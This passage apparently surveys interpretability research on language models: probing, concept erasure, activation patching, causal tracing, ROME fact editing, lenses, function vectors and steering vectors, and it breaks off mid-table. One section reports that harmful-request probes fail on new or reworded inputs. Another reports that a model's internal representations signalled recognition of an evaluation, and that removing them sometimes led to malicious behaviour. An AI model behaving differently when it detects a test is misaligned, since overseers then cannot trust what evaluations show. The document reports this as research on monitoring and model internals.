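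| Method | Score after erasing the property | Score after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0 | 9.2 |
| Mean projection | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| LEACE | 48.2 | 56.5 |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the property. A fall from 57 to 17 is therefore no evidence that BERT needed the property, since removing that much of anything would have ruined its predictions. With LEACE, deleting random directions lowered the score by less than half a point, while deleting the property lowered it by nearly nine. This is much better evidence that BERT used the property, though some of that drop may come from removing correlated concepts.

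These results weaken the argument that Elazar and colleagues based on the sizes of the drops. The conclusion that probe accuracy doesn't measure whether a model uses the information still holds, because the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues independently support it.

### Nudging and deleting

Giulianelli and colleagues took their result as evidence that probes find features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues warned against inferring use from probes. Both can be right, because the first claim is about one property in one LSTM and the second is about whether probe accuracy predicts use across many properties in BERT. A model could use the grammatical number that a probe finds even if it rarely used the other properties that probes find.

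Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether a model uses the subject's number to choose between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest", a choice it can't make reliably without that information. Elazar and colleagues instead measured the prediction of words in general, and many words are easy to guess without a label for their part of speech.

Nudging and deleting also test different things. A nudge tests whether a change along a direction is enough to alter the output. It leaves most of the activation unchanged, but it can succeed on a direction that the model doesn't normally use, as with the constant coordinate in the first toy model. Deletion tests whether the model still performs well without the information. It can miss a concept that the model uses if later layers can recompute it from the other words, and it can exaggerate a concept's importance by removing other concepts along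 with it. Nudging is more relevant to steering a model, while deletion is more relevant to explaining how the unaltered model works.

### Probes for harmful requests

More recently, researchers have used probes to detect dangerous requests from a language model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on data unlike the training set. They trained probes on the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to distinguish one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones, then tested them on three new sets. The table includes the best and worst results on the new harmful requests.

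| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | New harmless requests | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

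On new data, the probes labelled most requests harmless, whether they were or not. Probes on the first and middle layers failed similarly, as did probes on models without safety training.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data, and usually over 95%. So the probes' near-perfect scores there do not show that they had learned to recognize harm. Wang and colleagues did not report how the classifier did on the new datasets, where it might fail as badly as the probes did.

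They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Alarming words also misled the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process.

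When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, so the failure was in what the probes had learned from their examples. Each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so the results don't establish that the flaw is inherent to probing, as Wang and colleagues suggest it is. Any difference in style between the two datasets was enough to separate them, and nothing in the training favored harm over style. Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot probe ignored the instruction until they retrained it on swapped instructions, which suggests that more varied examples could help. A steering vector made from the same two datasets could likewise change the style of a request instead of how harmful the model judges it to be.

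## 2020–2026: locating where a transformer stores and moves information

Nudging or deleting part of an activation can produce values the model would never compute itself. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing an activation with one the model computed on a different input. It doesn't require a probe. A researcher chooses two inputs that lead to different outputs, then patches activations from one run into the other to find which ones account for the difference.

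### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from medical statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease, the drug has both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Statisticians call the aspirin a mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

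Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. They define three effects, each as a proportional change in y:

- The total effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man". Here it is 13.1/0.14 - 1, or about 93.
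- The direct effect comes from changing the word while holding the mediator at its value for "nurse".
- The indirect effect comes from keeping the word "nurse" but giving the mediator its value for "man".

Measuring the indirect effect is called activation patching. If copying one neuron's value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run doubled y from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

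"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" (2020) studied attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" would continue a sentence about the nurse and "was screaming" one about the farmer. It replaced each head's attention weights with those from a run with "he" in place of "she", and measured the effect on the relative probability of the two continuations. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads in this way had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Many of the other 134 heads also mattered, but they reduced the effect, and the selection favoured heads that increased it.

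The heads acted mostly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within 12% of the effect of patching them all together. In the neuron tests, which used the sentences about professions, the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Much of that bias was therefore already present in the vector for "nurse" before the model had added much context.

### Tracing a fact

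Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a good model completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
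2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information is.

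For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.6, for example, it would have recovered (0.6 - 0.001) / (0.923 - 0.001), or 65%, of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward block had little effect, so they restored these outputs in ten neighbouring layers at once.

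| Run | Average probability of the correct word |
|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% |
| Corrupted | 8.5% |
| Residual stream restored at the subject's last token, layer 15 | 15.0% |
| Feed-forward outputs restored at the subject's last token, around layer 17 | 15.0% |
| Attention outputs restored at the prompt's last token, around layer 32 | 16.5% |

(The main text gives the gain at layer 15 as 8.7 percentage points, but these figures, from the paper's appendix, imply 6.5.)

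The new finding was the effect at the last token of the subject. It appeared many layers earlier than the effect at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model computes its prediction from that position. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability by about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

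The averages don't hold in every case. When the model placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, for example, it relied on the token "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric".

The direction of patching can also change the result. Suppose two heads both carry the word "Seattle" and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting either head in a clean run has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring just one has no effect, but corrupting either one removes the answer. Restoring activations one at a time can therefore miss parts of a mechanism that work only in combination.

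### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea that feed-forward blocks store facts builds on work by Geva and colleagues, who argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that a feed-forward block works like a lookup table. If we leave out the constants, we can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

FeedForward(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The key kᵢ contains the weights that lead into neuron i, and the value vᵢ contains the weights that lead out of it. The dot product measures how well the input matches the key, the non-linear function f turns the match into a strength mᵢ, and the block multiplies vᵢ by mᵢ and adds the result to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to certain patterns in the text, and that its value raises the scores of the tokens that tend to follow them. For instance, a key that matches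 "The Space Needle is in" might have a value that raises the score of "Seattle".

Each value, scaled to length one, is a direction, so a feed-forward block adds directions to the residual stream much as a person adds a steering vector, with a strength that depends on the text. In 2022, Geva and colleagues described these additions as promoting concepts in the output vocabulary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons read this way with the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks trained specifically to find interpretable features.

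### Writing a new fact

If a feed-forward block stores the location of the Space Needle, it should be possible to overwrite it. Meng and colleagues did this with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). They treat the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k, the values of all the block's neurons, into an output Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they

1. compute the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neuron values at its last token over 50 short texts that end with the name
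2. search by gradient descent for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when they substitute it at that token, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a"
3. change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The new matrix is

W_new = W + (v\* - Wk\*)uᵀ / (u · k\*), with u = C⁻¹k\*

C records how the neuron values vary together across Wikipedia text. To see what the edit does to other subjects, we can multiply the new matrix by any key k:

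W_new k = Wk + (v\* - Wk\*) × (u · k) / (u · k\*)

For the Space Needle's key, the last fraction is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. A key with u · k = 0 keeps its old output. If the fraction is 0.3 for another tower's key, its output changes in the same direction as the Space Needle's but by 30% as much, which could be enough to affect the location the model gives for that tower too.

The second step already produces a vector that changes the model's answer when inserted into an activation. The third step makes the change permanent.

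Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired word a higher probability than the alternative. The desired word is the new one for paraphrases and the old one for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
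| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tested that did well in all three columns. But paraphrases are a limited test of whether a model has learned a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested whether edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms, and found much lower scores. It concludes that ROME changes an association between particular tokens, and describes what the model stores as "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". Meng and colleagues had already noted that a fact and its reverse need separate edits.

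### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to check whether the pattern also held for individual facts. If tracing locates a fact, then editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places in that layer.

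A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not mean that editing that layer worked better. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was -0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet methods such as ROME successfully change those facts by editing layers within that range.

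The edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. This high success rate also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by corrupting the subject and editing the model to give the correct answer anyway. Editing success was then related to the tracing effect, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

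Despite these results, causal tracing may still be right about the unedited model. It shows that a restored activation carries enough information to bring back the right answer. An edit only has to insert a strong enough signal somewhere on the path to the output, and later layers may pass that signal on even if the original fact came from elsewhere. Researchers who trace a behaviour to one layer therefore still need to try steering at others.

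### Reading a middle layer as words

Patching shows that an activation matters without showing what it contains. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, gives a quick answer by skipping the remaining layers. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the steps that normally come at the very end:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U turns a vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Ranking the tokens by score at each layer lets a researcher see how the prediction develops.

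The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing in a middle layer as at the end. Suppose the toy model with the words "good" and "bad" has the activation (1, -3) in a middle layer, and the remaining layers rotate it a quarter turn to (3, 1). The final scores are 4 for "good" and 2 for "bad". The logit lens applied to the middle layer gives -2 for "good" and 4 for "bad", so it wrongly predicts "bad" with over 99% probability.

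*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some real models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a trained translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b, and applies the final steps to Ah + b. Training minimises the difference between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. In the toy example, training would make A the quarter turn, and the tuned lens would correctly give "good" a probability of 88%.

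The translator is a kind of linear probe trained to predict the model's own output, so it too may use information that the later layers ignore.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained translator with one that they compute from the model's gradients. If h changes slightly at a middle layer, the final vectors at that position and later ones change too. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each final coordinate per small change in each coordinate of h. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer, and then read the activation with

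Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Each row of W_U J is a direction for one vocabulary token. Moving an activation slightly along that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the token, at that position or a later one. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with the word's role in that context. However, effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others cancel in the average.

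In one example, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but in the middle layers the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". The lens showed mostly noise in the first third of the network and the next token in the last few layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on these directions, which gives better evidence that the model uses them. When they suppressed activity along them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. In safety tests, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had recognised an evaluation, and removing them sometimes made the model behave maliciously. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved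 even without interruptions, and words like "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of those words largely reversed the improvement.

They compare this set of representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, where a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they note that it lacks the brain's recurrent loops. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, though they suggest extensions for longer phrases. It also has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so an activation can be split in many ways unless the researcher limits how many directions may be active at once. They call that limit somewhat arbitrary.

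Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They mention that the study changed while they were discussing it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions, so they were closer to it than ordinary reviewers would be.

### Many patches from one gradient

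Patching every activation is expensive. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens has 480 residual-stream vectors to restore, each of which takes its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together. If a is an activation and F is the output score, such as the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", then

effect of restoring a ≈ (a_clean - a_corrupted) · ∇F

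where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to a in the corrupted run. The clean and corrupted runs supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every token and layer. This is the first-order prediction from the discussion of concept vectors, with the difference between two runs as the step.

Estimating a patch's effect from the gradient fails because a patch is seldom a small step. Suppose an attention head has scores of 10 and 0 for two tokens, so it gives the first a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowers the first score to -10, the weight falls to 0.00005. But the gradient at the starting point is tiny, so the estimated fall is only 0.0009, and the head looks unimportant.

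Gradient estimates can also be wrong when effects partly cancel. If an activation raises the output by 3 through one route and lowers it by 2 through another, its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates for the two routes are 2.5 and -2.5, the estimated total is 0.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found that attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tested, but that it missed important components because of two kinds of failure, and they proposed a correction for each. Another option is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does, but this requires more passes through the model.

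In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use patterns in the errors to correct the estimates. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Within a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components. If the sample's errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, each of those estimates goes up by 0.2. They use the remaining runs to check the largest estimates.

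On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error modestly, by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Results were better with many prompts for the same task, because each component's error tends to be similar across prompts. Corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task.

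In 2025, Anthropic researchers extended gradient-based attribution from neurons and heads to learned features. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute built from such features, then froze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt. This made the direct effect of one feature on a later one exactly equal to the first feature's activation times a constant, which removed the error that a linear approximation makes over large changes. They drew the features as points and the effects as arrows to form an attribution graph. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin".

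The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original. It also doesn't show why each attention head attended where it did. The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. For example, when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Vectors that carry a task

If a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model can work out that it should answer "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to find where the model represents the task itself, and then turned the result into a vector that they could add to other prompts:

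1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and computed each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. They averaged the rise over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
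5. For each task, they added together the average outputs of the selected heads. They call the sum a function vector.

They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving antonyms, French translations and capital cities.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
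|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector brings out. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vectors and no examples was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

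Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J, accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', with various words in place of x, GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

A function vector differs from the offsets used in word-vector arithmetic. No single offset can turn words into their antonyms, because if hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, then v must be zero. The function vector seems instead to cause later layers to carry out the task, which would explain why adding it near the end of the network had much less effect.

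The content of a function vector is hard to read as words. The unembedding turns the vector for capitals into "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but it turns the one for French translation into nonsense. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched the top 100 words of the originals. The substitute for antonyms scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same method to rank heads over 37 tasks. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the method alongside task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues found independently in 2023. Task vectors are taken directly from the residual stream, without selecting heads.

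Todd and colleagues also added and subtracted function vectors. To make GPT-J give the capital of the last country in a list, they took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for giving the capital of the first item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the combined vector, the model answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples and 15% for a function vector extracted from the task directly. The same method produced the correct antonym of the last word in a list only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for ten examples. They suggest that the method works when the model uses separate mechanisms to choose a word from the list and to transform it.

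## 2019–2022: the first changes to a transformer's output through its activations

Researchers began changing transformers' output through their activations in 2019, four years before function vectors. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 towards a topic or a sentiment without retraining it. They adjusted its activations using the gradient of a small classifier, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done to correct an LSTM's verbs.

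### A gradient step before every token

The method starts from Bayes' rule:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

GPT-2 provides the first factor, and an "attribute model" provides the second. For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and its score is the log of the total probability that one of them comes next. For sentiment, it is a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters, trained on labelled film reviews.

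As GPT-2 writes, each attention block stores two vectors for every token so far, a key and a value. (These are not the keys and values of feed-forward blocks.) The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values contain the information that the block averages with those weights. Everything the model carries forward from earlier tokens passes through this store, H, so Dathathri and colleagues changed only H. Before each new token, they

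1. ran the model and computed the attribute model's score
2. computed the gradient of that score with respect to H, and updated a running change, ΔH, which starts at zero:

   ΔH ← ΔH + α × gradient / |gradient|^γ

3. repeated this 3 to 10 times, then ran the model with H + ΔH and drew the next token.

Here α sets the size of the step, and γ sets how far the length of the gradient affects it.

Unchecked, these steps soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but reads badly. Two terms counteract this. One adds a penalty to the gradient for moving the next-token probabilities away from GPT-2's own. The other mixes the new and old probabilities when the model draws a token:

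p(token) ∝ p_new(token)^0.9 × p_old(token)^0.1

The exponent on p_new varied between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and the gradient steps raise the first word's probability from 0.1% to 60%. With an exponent of 0.9, the mixture lowers that to 42%, because the original model assigned the word such a low probability.

Human raters judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment, and scored its fluency from 1 to 5.

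| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unmodified, best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Changed activations, best of several samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, changing the activations clearly worked. For sentiment, it did no better on average than using the attribute model to select the best of several ordinary samples, and the resulting text was less fluent. Changing the activations raised the share of positive texts from 4% to 42%, but the share of negative ones only from 35% to 38%. The two techniques worked best together, and the combination came close to CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow such instructions. CTRL did somewhat better on sentiment and somewhat worse on topics.

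Dathathri and colleagues also followed the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards to try to make the model's output less toxic. On prompts designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts naming ethnic groups, the share fell for two, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose for the third, from 8% to 10%.

The gradient pushes the output towards whatever raises the score, which may not be the intended topic. One sample steered towards outer space described a pizza restaurant with "seating space" and used the word "space" about ten times in a sentence.

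The method is also slow. Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass, so generating a single token takes roughly 7 to 21 passes, compared with one for GPT-2 alone. Because the gradient depends on the text so far, the method doesn't produce a direction that a researcher could save and reuse.

### One vector for one sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that they could save. They chose a sentence and searched for a vector z that would make GPT-2 write it from nothing but a marker for the start of the text. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and kept its weights fixed. Starting from random numbers, they adjusted z by gradient descent for up to 500 steps to maximise

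log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_(T-1), z)

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the sentence. They called the result a steering vector.

They tested this on sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and used BLEU to compare the model's output with the target. Adding z in layer 6 at every position gave a perfect score of 100, and adding it only at the first position gave 99.8. Adding it to the embeddings gave 34, and just before the unembedding, 7. The last result makes sense because a vector added there changes each word's score by the same amount at every position, which doesn't help the model put different words in order.

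Subramani and colleagues suggest that the information needed to produce a sentence is already in the model. Recovering a sentence perfectly from a vector is weak evidence for this, because the vector has enough room to store the whole sentence. They estimate that its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes, while 128 words of plain text take up about 900. Better evidence is that sequences of random tokens were harder to recover than real sentences of the same length, so the vector must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about English.

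To change the sentiment of a restaurant review, they averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and of 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the review's own vector:

z_new = z + λ(average z of target sentiment - average z of original sentiment)

This is word-vector arithmetic applied to whole sentences. With λ at 0.5 or 1, "the desserts were very bland" did not change. At 1.5, "bland" became "tasty". Steering from positive to negative with λ at 1.5 turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". At 2, the result was "the taste is unpleasant".

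The results were comparable to those of several systems built for the task when sentiment accuracy was plotted against similarity to the original. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, though on a different test set.

They also tried 19 other changes of style, again with 100 sentences per class, and measured how many words matched a human rewrite.

| Change | Steering vectors | Best of the trained systems compared |
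|---|---|---|
| Emphasise an adjective | 0.774 | 0.676 |
| Add information | 0.772 | 0.493 |
| Move a phrase from front to back | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Active to passive | 0.666 | 0.836 |
| Change to past tense | 0.478 | 0.935 |

These scores are hard to interpret because the method may often have left the sentence unchanged. They come from λ = 0.25, and the restaurant sentences above did not change even at λ = 1. An unchanged copy would match most of the words in a reference rewrite that changes little, and the comparison does not include a score for copying. The method also does best on small changes, as it would if it were often copying.

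The offset between sentiments can be reused, but editing each sentence still requires first finding a separate vector for it, which takes up to 500 more steps.

### A board inside a model of Othello

A board game, unlike a review, has an exact state against which researchers can check an edit to a model's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board.

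Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "F4", without giving it the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

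Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% when reading from the transformer's best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a linear form.

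To test whether the model used this representation, they edited it. To turn the white disc on E6 black, for example, they computed the non-linear probe's error relative to the desired board and moved the activation against the gradient of that error, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done to correct verbs. They did this at the latest move, in the fourth layer and every layer after it. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations that still contain the old board.

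If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most likely moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never seen such boards in training, so it could not have memorised their legal moves. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board encoded in its activations than a few sampled reviews would be, because there is a single correct set of moves and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce it.

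### Black and white, or mine and yours?

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model's representation of the board was linear after all. The model tracks which discs belong to the current player rather than which are black or white, so its representation changes with every turn.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, m, is 1 if the disc on E6 belongs to the current player and -1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, t, is 1 on black's turns and -1 on white's.

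| Disc on E6 | Turn | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | -1 | -1 |
| White | Black | -1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | -1 |

The disc is black when m and t have the same sign, a kind of pattern that linear probes miss. Whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", however, depends only on m.

Relabelling the squares raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the non-linear probe for colours. A linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the rest would score about 75%, because about half the squares are empty on average.

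Linear probes made the edit simple. To make a disc "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the model's board and left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a shortcut for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation in late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

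*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later extended the experiments to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

The main lesson for steering is that a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when a good direction exists. This was easy to correct in Othello because the rules determine the true state of every square, and the alternative to labelling squares by colour was fairly obvious in hindsight. For a concept such as honesty, researchers have no rules that determine the true labels and no obvious alternative labels to try.

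### Truth without labels

Truth is particularly hard to label because people may not know the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a direction for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, provides the kind of direction used in steering, but does not itself change the model's output.

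"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that one version was true and the other false. It recorded the model's activations for both, then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from that of each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from that of each "No" version. Without this subtraction, a probe could separate the two groups by the last word alone.

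A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

loss = [p⁺ - (1 - p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second requires one of them to be near 0, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
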